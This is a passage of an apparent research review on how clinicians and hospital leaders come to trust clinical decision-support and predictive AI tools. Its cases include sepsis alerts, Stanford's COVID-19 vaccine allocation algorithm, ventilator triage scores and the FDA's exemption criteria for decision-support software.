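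### Senior doctors and the colleagues they think need help

For *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors at a Canadian teaching hospital who assessed 12 to 15 arriving patients an hour. During the last hour of a shift, a researcher entered each patient's details into a program called Isabel and showed the doctor its list of possible diagnoses.

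All 13 found it hard to imagine making a mistake that the program would correct, but most thought it could help less experienced colleagues. The emergency doctors at Duke similarly recommended Sepsis Watch for doctors in training and for hospitals with fewer resources. In the English trusts, senior staff thought the alerts were most useful to junior staff.

No junior doctors took part in these surveys and interviews. None volunteered for the English interviews, which took place during strikes and heavy workloads, and trainees did not work in triage at the Canadian hospital. Less experienced staff may well benefit most from good advice, but they were also the most likely to follow bad advice in the mammogram experiment.

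Some of the doctors' doubts about Isabel came from missing information. They assumed that its list of diagnoses ran from most to least likely, and thought less of the program when the order seemed wrong. It also wasn't obvious to them that the program had only the triage nurse's brief notes to work from. A short statement of what the order meant and where the data came from might have helped them judge the program more fairly, even if it didn't explain any individual diagnosis.

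### Doctors and nurses

The Duke interviews offer the most direct comparison between the professions. The nurses spoke highly of Sepsis Watch's accuracy, while the emergency doctors trusted it less. One doctor said that ordering blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, reliably led to a call an hour later. Such a call mostly repeated what the doctor already suspected, as the first Epic model's warnings sometimes did. Another doctor recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call about them.

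The nurses saw different evidence from the doctors. One intensive-care nurse reported later receiving many of the patients the system had flagged in the emergency department. The project team also trained the nurses in person and gave them data on the program's success, whereas doctors learned about the program in faculty meetings and by email. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop it, compared with one of the seven doctors. The difference in trust may therefore reflect what each group had seen and heard more than their professions.

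The nurses had little power to act on their trust. One nurse said that when a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, the nurse did not argue, because the doctor knew the patient and the nurse was only looking at a screen. With TREWS, too, nurses could assess a patient but not order treatment. A nurse who agrees with a warning may therefore have to persuade someone else to follow it. That can be difficult when the two don't know each other, as often happened at Duke. Members of the sepsis team at one English trust sometimes felt that colleagues saw them as interfering.

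A doctor who dismisses a software warning may also be overruling a nurse who would have followed it. If the log records only the dismissal, a researcher can't tell that the nurse disagreed. Triage is different because the nurse usually assigns the triage level.

The Duke nurses still had some discretion over when to call. They grouped patients to make fewer calls, avoided calling during shift changes, and often waited for more test results. Waiting for results gave them a stronger case but could delay treatment. Reaching a doctor who was busy resuscitating another patient could take an hour or two. Doctors said a call got their attention better than an automated alert, but they found calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. Duke later stopped requiring nurses to call about patients whom the doctor had already started treating or had clearly ruled out.

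### How hospital leaders test predictive models

Leaders see a system's overall results if the hospital collects them, but individual clinicians seldom do. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analyzed a national survey in which 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals had evaluated their models with data from their own hospital or health system.

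| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or most models, 2023 | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| All or most models, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| At least a few models, 2024 | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Respondent did not know, 2024 | 15% | 21% | 18% |

A University of Minnesota research brief on work led by Paige Nong reports rates of 61% for accuracy testing and 44% for bias testing. Those figures are close to the 2023 results, so the 2024 survey suggests that testing has since become more thorough.

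Hospitals with fewer resources are much less likely to test their models. In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. For bias, the figures were 31% and 62%. Nong warns that poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf products that may not suit their patients, while richer ones can design and test their own.

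Even the higher figures may overstate local testing. A health system could test a model once on pooled data, and each of its hospitals could then report an evaluation. Pooled results can hide large differences between sites, like those in the tests of the updated Epic sepsis model. The survey also did not measure how thorough the tests were or whether anyone acted on the results. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and usually one person, typically the chief information officer, answered for the hospital.

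Responsibility for evaluation is often shared. In 2024, 66% of the hospitals named a committee or task force for predictive AI as responsible, 60% named department leaders, 55% a senior executive and 41% information technology staff. Three quarters named more than one group, counting committees for decision support in general, and 3% named nobody. Several groups can bring different expertise, but each may assume that another is monitoring the results.

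Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems use AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. A hospital can compare a model's past predictions with patients' outcomes without such an environment, so this is consistent with the national survey. However, it suggests that many health systems would find it harder to test new tools before staff use them.

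*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that software that generates text or other content has become more common than predictive models, based on a 2025 survey answered by 2,351 hospitals. Measures such as sensitivity suit a sepsis warning but not a drafted discharge summary, so a hospital that tests its predictive models well may still have no good way to test its generative tools.

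### What persuades leaders and bedside staff

There is less direct evidence about what persuades executives than about what persuades clinicians. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) describes oversight of predictive models as an emerging priority for hospital boards and cites bias, declining accuracy, integration errors and regulatory scrutiny as concerns. *5 self-inflicted AI wounds health systems make* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that clinical leaders identified recurring failures of AI strategy that put patient safety and financial return at risk.

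Leaders also do not all agree. Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, reports that chief medical, nursing and informatics officers at major health systems think AI investment is outpacing strategic discipline. Both articles are trade reporting, so they are better evidence that these concerns exist than of how common they are.

Hospitals' purchases suggest that convenience also matters. In the 2024 survey, 90% of hospitals using the leading supplier of record software had predictive AI, compared with 50% of those using other suppliers. Buying from an existing supplier saves work, though the leading supplier's customers may also be larger and richer. Among hospitals with predictive AI, its use for billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61% in one year, while its use for recommending treatments rose by only 2 percentage points. Executives may therefore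 have good reasons to buy AI that have little to do with whether a doctor should believe a particular warning.

Leaders and bedside staff both base their trust in a system partly on patient safety and its accuracy with local patients. Bedside staff also judge it by how it performs for patients they know, whether they can overrule it and how often it interrupts them. Leaders have to consider its cost, regulation and results across the whole hospital.

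Some apparent differences between clinicians and administrators may come from experience. Lazzarino cites a study in which hospital leaders distrusted machine-learning sepsis alerts more than rule-based ones. The clinicians who used TREWS had also worked with the poor rule-based alert it replaced, and all of them preferred TREWS. Leaders who saw a similar comparison from their own wards might change their minds.

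### Why stated trust may not predict reliance

Clinicians answering the same question about AI may have different things in mind. In *Clinician Perspectives on Decision Support and AI-based Decision Support*, 20 staff at a pediatric emergency department differed in how they understood "decision support" and "AI-based decision support", and some had no clear definition. For example, one survey respondent who says she trusts AI may be thinking of a tool that reads X-rays, while another may be thinking of a chatbot.

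People are also bad at reporting their own errors. TREWS users said an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not sway them. Yet biased predictions did sway clinicians in the experiment on respiratory failure, and doctors can't easily tell when this has happened to them. At Emory, 79% of respondents agreed that overreliance on AI is a risk, but those who agreed may have been thinking of their colleagues rather than themselves. One TREWS user, for example, feared that many people would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do".

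Distrust does not always prevent reliance. Some doctors at Duke who doubted a Sepsis Watch warning said they still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Fear of blame could have a similar effect. The doctors who tried Isabel did not want its suggestions in the patient's record, because a court might later ask why they had ignored one. If the suggestions were recorded, a doctor might protect herself by ordering a test she thought unnecessary, and a researcher who saw only the order might wrongly conclude that she trusted the suggestion.

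Time pressure could widen the gap between what clinicians say and what they do. The Emory clinicians trusted AI least for patients whose care often leaves the least time to check its advice. In the experiment with pathologists, a countdown slightly increased reliance on AI. An intensive-care doctor who says she would distrust a recommendation might still accept it when her patient's blood pressure is falling and she has no time to check it.

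Darla and colleagues propose surveying the same clinicians again after they have used the PRECISE alert. If the researchers could also match each clinician's survey answers with how they responded to real alerts, they could see whether clinicians who reported less trust rejected more recommendations. They would then need to review the patients' records to find out whether the rejected recommendations had been wrong.

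## Cases of systems that carry out a hospital's priorities

Software that predicts outcomes accurately can still rank people in an order the hospital did not want. The TREWS user's point that relying on the tool meant applying its creators' judgment holds for any system that ranks people. The effects of that judgment are clearest when something is scarce, because moving one person up a list moves someone else down.

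### From a stated priority to an action

Faithful implementation means that a system's outputs match the institution's stated priorities. It depends on a chain of six links, each of which can fail even when the software runs exactly as written. The table's example is an invented hospital that is vaccinating its staff.

| Link | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priority | Protect the most exposed staff first | Managers disagree on whether "exposed" means likely to catch the virus or likely to die of it |
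| Written rule | Rank employees by their exposure at work | Cleaners who work for a contractor are not employees |
| Measurable stand-in | The infection rate in a person's department | Some people work in many departments, or at home |
| Weights and thresholds | Exposure and age earn points, and the top 5,000 people get a dose | Age decides most of the ranking |
| Output | A ranked list | Nobody compares the list with the stated priority |
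| Action | Managers invite the people on the list | Some don't come, and their doses go to whoever is nearby |

To find these failures, someone has to compare the software's output with the hospital's priority. Testing the software against its written specification would miss them all, because none is a programming error. A system can also carry out a priority at first and fail to do so later. For example, sepsis warnings became a poorer guide to bacterial infection when COVID-19 arrived.

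Errors can enter when priorities are turned into rules, before anyone writes software. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) argue in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* that the US plan for distributing COVID-19 vaccines violated its own principles. A federal advisory committee wanted to maximize benefits, promote justice and reduce health inequities, but for one phase it counted people as at high risk of death only if they were at least 75. A healthy 76-year-old therefore counted as high-risk, while a 70-year-old with severe heart disease did not. A defender of the rule could reply that staff can check an age in seconds, and that a rule closer to the principles might have saved fewer people if it had slowed vaccination.

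### The Stanford vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had 5,000 doses for its first round of Covid-19 vaccinations. Its list of recipients included only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reported that the list included higher-ranking doctors who had less contact with patients. That same week, the hospital had asked residents to volunteer to work in intensive care.

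People at Stanford described the list's purpose in different ways. Leaders told the chief residents that it gave priority to staff at the highest risk of infection and also considered age and the unit where a person worked, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, said it favored workers over 65 or under 25, people from hard-hit communities, and people likely to catch the virus outside the hospital. The California Department of Public Health's *CDPH Allocation Guidelines for COVID-19 Vaccine During Phase 1A* (2020) focused on people whose work in health care exposed them to the virus.

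Leonard's account comes from The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020), which also published a slide of the scoring rule. Each employee received a score from 0 to 3.48, and a higher score meant an earlier vaccination. Employees earned points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, and for criteria taken from the state guidance. According to GovTech's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, they also earned points for their job and department, based on how common COVID-19 was there, the percentage of tests that were positive, and the percentage of all tests collected there. People wrote these rules by hand, according to PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, so the software did not learn them from data.

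Residents ranked low for at least two reasons. Most fell between the lower and upper age bands. They also rotated between units, so they had no assigned location to enter into the calculation and apparently earned few or no points for the wards where they treated infected patients.

Leonard said the rule placed most residents within the first 10,000 doses, but leaders did not realize that almost none would be in the first 5,000. The order might therefore have looked acceptable to someone who had not checked where the supply ran out. Counting how many people from each staff group came before that point would have exposed the problem.

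Accounts differ on when leaders found out about the error. The chief residents wrote that leaders had identified it on Tuesday, December 15, and decided not to revise the list before its release that week. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, would not tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known of an error in the algorithm. He said that people had taken lists sent out for review as final, and that the hospital began correcting course on Thursday morning. Both accounts could be true, but if the residents were right about Tuesday, a lack of time to check the output doesn't explain the failure well, because the administrators had days to act, while a triage nurse has minutes.

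On Friday, December 18, residents and fellows protested at the hospital. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reported about 100 protesters, and The Stanford Daily reported more than 200. A manager told the protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". One neurology resident objected that people had made the algorithm and reviewed its results several times. The hospital's leaders apologized that day and took complete responsibility. Sehgal had already told residents that giving them low priority "was not the intent at all", so by the leaders' own account the list did not match what they wanted.

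Staff had also begun to override the list themselves. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, asked colleagues on the list to bring a resident who treated patients to take their place. By Friday evening the hospital was vaccinating people in order of arrival, and one resident waited 90 minutes for her dose. This got vaccines to residents quickly but favored anyone who could leave work to stand in line. Parker and colleagues count accepting first-come, first-served allocation among the mistakes in the national plan.

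By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a vaccine dose. Stanford dropped the original algorithm and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. Its revised method still considered age and health but gave more weight to three levels of exposure, with emergency departments, intensive care and COVID-19 units at the top. Chief residents gained a say in hospital committees. Division chiefs, associate chairs and education leaders decided that faculty on the first list would wait until all frontline residents had received their doses, according to Leonard.

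### Missing data and misplaced weight

The two causes can interact, as an invented example shows. A hospital gives each employee 0 to 10 points for age and 0 to 10 for the infection rate in their department. A 28-year-old resident gets 2 points for age and 0 for infection rate, because she has no fixed department. A 64-year-old who works from home gets 8 points for age and 3 for the infection rate in a department he hasn't visited in months.

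| Version of the rule | Resident | Colleague at home |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 2 + 0 = 2 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Infection rate counts double | 2 + 0 = 2 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Resident gets the average rate of the units she works in | 2 + 8 = 10 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| The same, and people at home get no department points | 2 + 8 = 10 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

Doubling the weight on exposure, the obvious remedy, puts the resident further behind her colleague. Her exposure score is zero, so she gains nothing, while he gains three points for exposure he doesn't have. Filling in her missing data isn't quite enough to put her ahead. She moves ahead only when the rule measures exposure properly for both of them, and it then works with the original weights.

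Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and health policy researcher, reviewed Stanford's rule for the San Francisco Chronicle and thought it gave too much weight to the risk of serious illness and too little to the risk of infection. He may be right, but Stanford declined to discuss the algorithm, and without employees' scores outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the weights and how much from missing locations. A safer program would have required a location before scoring an employee.

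### Cost as a stand-in for need

Stanford's residents could see that the list was wrong because they knew who treated infected patients. A bad proxy is harder to notice when no single result looks strange. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes such a case. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and health systems treated that prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

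Patients who have trouble getting care can cost less than equally ill patients who get it easily. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. A program that accepts only patients with a predicted cost above $10,000 will accept the first and reject the second, even if both predictions are exactly right.

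In the real data, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. These figures measure who would qualify for help, not how much healthier the additional patients would become.

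A doctor looking at one patient's score was unlikely to discover the problem. Even an accurate explanation of which measurements raised the score would have explained a prediction of cost, not illness. The doctor needed to learn what outcome the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, and someone had to compare scores with illness across thousands of patients. Clinicians deciding whether to override a system usually have no opportunity to do either.

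### Ventilator scores and triage officers

Early in the pandemic, hospitals feared running out of ventilators. A widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which *Lottery or Triage* summarizes, recommended that they try to save the most lives and avoid treating patients in order of arrival. It also recommended choosing at random between patients with similar prospects and applying the same principles to all patients, whatever their disease.

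Many hospitals and US states planned to rank patients partly by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score from 0 to 24 that measures how badly six organ systems are failing. Plans often gave the decision to a triage officer or committee with no role in treating the patients. A treating doctor has a duty to her own patient and may find it very hard to take away that patient's ventilator to give it to a stranger. A fixed score also gives tired people a quick procedure, and two officers who apply it to the same patient should reach the same answer. But an officer who sees only the score can't notice what the doctor at the bedside would, such as a laboratory value that makes the patient look sicker than she is.

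The SOFA score only estimates a patient's chance of survival, and it may be less accurate for some patients than for others. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) applied one health system's policy to patients at two hospitals and found no association between race or ethnicity and the priority they would have received. Larger American studies compared SOFA scores with actual deaths and found that the score tended to overestimate the risk of death for Black patients.

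These findings are compatible because two groups can have the same average score but different death rates at a given score. Suppose Black and white patients have the same average score, but among patients with a score of 8, 30% of the Black patients die and 38% of the white patients do. Comparing average scores would reveal no disparity. But a hospital that wants to save the most lives should give the Black patients with that score priority, while the score ranks both groups equally. One possible cause is that SOFA treats a high level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, as a sign of failing kidneys. Long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, also raises creatinine.

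Hospitals very rarely used these rules to decide who would get a ventilator. Instead, they found more machines, moved patients and spread their staff across more patients. New York State had published ventilator guidelines in 2015 but did not activate them in the spring of 2020, when its hospitals were under extreme pressure. Some other states, including Idaho in 2021, did later activate crisis standards, but those cover many kinds of shortage, so activating them doesn't mean that anyone ranked patients for ventilators. Almost all the evidence on accuracy and fairness therefore comes from applying the rules to records afterward. That evidence can't show how often triage officers would have departed from a score, or whether families and staff would have accepted their decisions.

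### Matching a system to the people who use it

If people distrust systems with the wrong priorities, they might trust one that shares their own. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, is testing this idea in its In the Moment program, which concerns decisions such as battlefield triage, where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals decisions made by a human, an ordinary algorithm and an algorithm matched to human decision-makers, without saying who or what made each one, and ask which of the three they would delegate to.

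In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers first measured how much each person's decisions depended on four attributes: whether patients were to blame for their situation, whether patients belonged to the medic's own unit, the medic's own safety, and a preference for searching for more casualties over staying with current ones. Participants then rated their trust in AI decision-makers whose choices were similar to or different from their own.

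People trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled theirs, but the correlation was modest (about 0.22), so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between a matched AI and a baseline AI, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time.

The second figure could reflect only a small preference, though it seems much more impressive than the first. If every medic rated the matched AI 3.6 out of 5 and the baseline 3.5, all of them would choose the matched one. A choice between two algorithms also can't show whether a medic would rather make the decision herself.

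*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot experiment from the same program that tested whether explanations add to the effect. The 263 participants, civilians with no medical training, made choices in written triage scenarios and then rated their trust in an AI that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario. Some saw the AI's explanation automatically, some had to press a button to see it, and others got none. When the AI agreed with them, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high as when it disagreed.

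Smith and colleagues' figures don't support their suggestion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI. By a rough calculation from the reported estimates, showing an explanation raised the odds of a higher rating by about 10% when the AI agreed and about 50% when it disagreed. Both increases could easily be due to chance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that agreement increases trust, but weak evidence that explanations have any effect.

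Neither experiment can show that the additional trust was deserved. The scenarios had no right answers, so nobody could count how often people followed bad advice. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, write that researchers need to evaluate whether matched systems are better as well as more trusted. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that a system serving people's interests will sometimes have to reduce their trust in it. A doctor who finds that a triage tool's priorities match her own might reasonably trust its ranking of two patients, but also wrongly trust its reading of their blood results.

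People may also agree with an AI's decision because they are mistaken about the reason for it. A medic might approve when an AI prioritizes the youngest casualty, assuming that it ranks casualties by life expectancy when it actually ranks them by severity of injury. The medic would disagree with the AI if the worst-injured casualty were an old man. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used a design that could detect this. Each participant considered everyday dilemmas with three AI advisors: one that matched the participant's values in both its decisions and its reasons, one that matched only in decisions, and one that matched only in reasons. A hospital could run the same comparison with triage cases.

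The military setting limits what hospitals can learn from In the Moment. Combat medics work with few supplies and sometimes under fire, and the program's second phase aims to delegate decisions with no human in the loop, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors. Decision support in hospitals leaves the final choice to a person. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* describes related British trials in which medics learned only after the exercise that they had been dealing with AI. This kept the AI label from affecting their reactions, but hospital staff would normally know they were using software.

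A hospital's priorities can differ from those of whoever is on duty. An AI matched to a medic who favors her own unit may earn her trust by treating other casualties unfairly. If each emergency doctor had a triage tool matched to her own views, two identical patients could wait different times depending on the shift. Staff might trust the tools more, but the hospital would lose the consistency of a common rule.

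### Language models with adjustable priorities

Language models make a hospital's priorities easy to change and to overlook. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of written triage scenarios in which each possible answer reflects a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses six attributes in military triage, including fairness, following protocol and continuing to care for current patients, and each has a high and a low setting.

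Whether a model favors current patients or new arrivals could decide who gets a hospital's only free monitored bed. A model set to favor current patients might recommend giving the bed to a man already under treatment rather than a woman who has just arrived, and the opposite setting might reverse that. If nobody chooses a setting, the model will still recommend one of them, and its written reasons may sound equally sensible either way.

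McVay and colleagues found that their adjusted models came closer to the intended priorities than the unadjusted ones on all four attributes, and this held for models from different developers. The improvement was larger than the variation among people's own scores, so on those scenarios, leaving a model at its default could matter more than which medic was on duty. But scenarios written to isolate one attribute are simpler than real cases, and a model that follows its setting in them may not do so with a long, untidy medical record.

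Disagreement among doctors makes it hard to judge models that carry out a hospital's priorities. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) starts from the premise that experts will disagree about triage for critical casualties. Suppose 60% of a hospital's doctors would treat patient A first and 40% would treat patient B first. Two doctors picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always chose A would agree with a random doctor 60% of the time, so it would score higher on agreement than the average doctor.

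In a hundred such cases, however, the doctors acting separately would treat the B patients first about forty times, and the model never would. If the doctors disagree because some are tired or misread the case, the model's consistency is an improvement. If they disagree because they weigh age or the chance of survival differently, the model applies the majority's answer to a moral question in every case, possibly without anyone noticing. A hospital could find out why they disagree by giving the same doctors the same cases twice. Those who change their answers are probably making errors, while those who repeat their answers and can defend them probably disagree about priorities.

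### Rules, committees and publication

The argument for a fixed rule is that it treats people in the same circumstances the same way, and that whoever applies it can be held to it. Within days of the Stanford slide becoming public, outsiders had pointed out problems with the weights. A committee that ranked the same employees by discussion might have left no record as easy to inspect.

Two other California health systems relied more on committees. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a committee of doctors, administrators and ethics experts put everyone working in high-risk areas, from doctors to janitors, in the same group. One surgical fellow there got her appointment by lottery. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated at UCSF were nurses and residents. Kaiser Permanente never considered using an algorithm, because its leaders did not want to delegate the decision.

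UCSF also used a rule, but one with fewer steps that could fail. Karen Hao, a journalist who investigated Stanford's algorithm, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that many of the hospitals she contacted usually considered only a person's department. She blamed Stanford's failure on the fact that no residents helped make the decision and staff had no way to report problems afterward. A hospital could fix both problems and still use a formula. But a rule based on department alone would treat a 64-year-old intensive-care nurse and her 28-year-old colleague alike, though the older nurse is much more likely to die if infected.

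In Stanford's defense, Sehgal made the related point that giving more weight to severe illness or hard-hit communities will put some younger staff lower, while giving more weight to contact with patients may come at the expense of other goals. Reasonable people can disagree about that choice. Following a rule faithfully doesn't improve the choice behind it, and it applies a bad choice to everybody. If a hospital decided that patients with better insurance should get beds first, bed-management software that followed this policy exactly would do more harm than software that followed it carelessly.

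Hospitals can limit the damage from a mistaken weight by using a weighted lottery. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes one at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which expected 450 doses of a preventive drug, enough for less than 1% of eligible people. Its advisory group of clinicians and community members wanted everyone eligible to have some chance. If a hospital with 20,000 staff, 1,300 of them residents, had 5,000 doses, an equal lottery would give residents about 325. If a mistake halved each resident's weight, they would still get about 180, whereas a ranked list with a cutoff could leave them with almost none. The drawback is that a lottery will give doses to some people at low risk while leaving out others at high risk.

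Publishing a rule before using it lets people find errors that its designers can't see. A Stanford resident who read that the score depended on her assigned location would have known that she didn't have one. Publication also makes it harder for leaders to blame "the algorithm" for a weight they chose. But most readers can check only their own score, so someone also has to run the rule on the whole staff list and publish the totals for each group. At Stanford, those totals would have shown that only seven of 1,300 residents would get a dose.

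Publishing a priority rule does not settle which priority is right, and it can encourage people to game the rule, for example by reporting a transfer to a ward with more infections. Publication helps most when staff have time to object and someone with authority has to answer them. After the protest, Stanford created a dashboard with daily figures for people vaccinated, doses available and expected shipments. Staff could use it to follow the rollout, but an employee would need the scoring rule and her own data to find out why she was still waiting.

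## Regulations and the assumption that clinicians can check the system

Publishing the rule a system follows helps only if someone has the time and knowledge to find mistakes in it. Regulations on medical software similarly assume that clinicians can check the system. American law exempts some decision support from device regulation partly because a professional can check it, and European law requires developers to design certain systems so that people can oversee them.

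### Four criteria for exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind developers, gives the agency's current interpretation of that exclusion. To be excluded, software must meet all four criteria in the table.

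| | The software must | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device | Software that detects abnormal rhythms in a heart tracing |
| 2 | Display, analyze or print medical information | Software that turns a CT scan into a 3D model of the airways |
| 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health professional | An insulin calculator for patients |
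| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it | A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without adequately disclosing the information it used |

Criterion 4 depends on whether clinicians can check the software's recommendations for themselves. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing its inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. The FDA warns against information overload and wants the most useful details to come first. These recommendations cover how the software was developed and why it gave an output, but not how often it has been right at the clinician's own hospital.

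The mammogram tool fails the FDA's standard even though doctors have time to check its recommendations. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but doctors can't see which variables affected a recommendation or whether the developers tested the tool on separate data. The FDA therefore expects clinicians to have both enough time and enough information to check a recommendation.

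Hospitals can still use software that fails a criterion. It counts as a device, and the FDA may review it before sale, so the agency takes over part of the checking from clinicians. That review has limits. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review by the head of the company Precoh, reports that randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared. It also cites an analysis that found most of the public summaries manufacturers file lack details of study design and sample size.

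### A sepsis warning and a guideline reminder

The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. Such software is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The TREWS alerts fit this description.

Another example is software that reminds a doctor to order a hemoglobin A1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar, for a patient with diabetes. It compares the patient's diagnosis and the date of the last test with practice guidelines. This software is not a device if it also meets Criterion 4. A doctor can check the reminder by looking at the date and the guideline, and a short delay rarely does harm.

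The FDA's distinction is based on how urgent the decision is and doesn't account for how busy the doctor is. Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day, each with two reminders that take a minute apiece to check. Checking them all would take 50 minutes, so she will probably accept most of them unchecked. That may be sensible, since a mistaken reminder usually does little harm. But in that case, the low stakes are a better justification for the exemption than her ability to review the advice.

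Warnings about drug interactions can be exempt too, yet medical students in the prescribing experiment often obeyed false ones without any time limit.

The law firm Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical", though the FDA's examples give some idea of its meaning. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours. It makes a similar distinction between advice on chronic back pain and on back pain after an injury. A doctor with several hours to act could check quite a lot, so the FDA's boundary doesn't closely follow the time a check would take.

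The boundary also depends on the software's intended use. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for some tools that suggest diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. But a doctor could use one of these tools for both a stable patient and a patient in shock, and the second use is time-critical whatever the developer intended.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under Criterion 3. In the January 6, 2026 version, the FDA moved this issue to Criterion 4, on the grounds that a professional would probably not have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete a leftover reference.

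Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Covington thinks the overall approach is the same. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says it is wrong to conclude that urgent tools are now exempt. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that urgent tools no longer automatically fail Criterion 3 but are still more likely to count as devices. Another National Law Review article gives the change more weight, saying the FDA "loosens the reins" on positions it had defended a year earlier.

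The move changes almost nothing for a sepsis warning, because the FDA still names it as a device, but it could matter more in borderline cases. Under the old reading, an urgent tool failed however easy it was to check. Criterion 4 concerns whether the clinician can check the tool, and the FDA lets developers meet it in ways other than those it recommends. A developer might try to show that a nurse can verify a particular urgent recommendation in ten seconds. That attempt could well fail, because the FDA also states flatly in the guidance that it does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet the criterion.

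*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. Newer experiments with time limits give the FDA's position some support, though their results conflict. A larger gap in the FDA's reasoning is its assumption that clinicians can properly review advice if they have enough time and information. Doctors have followed wrong advice even in experiments that gave them a good deal of time and training.

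The FDA says developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets Criterion 4. Such a test could include wrong recommendations and measure how many of them clinicians catch in the time they would normally have.

### A label for predictive tools

A separate American rule, HTI-1, covers software that stores patients' health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a federal certification program for this software, finalized the rule in 2023. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to let users see 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include who developed and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. People often call this information a "model card" and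 compare it to a nutrition label. Developers must also identify and reduce the tool's risks.

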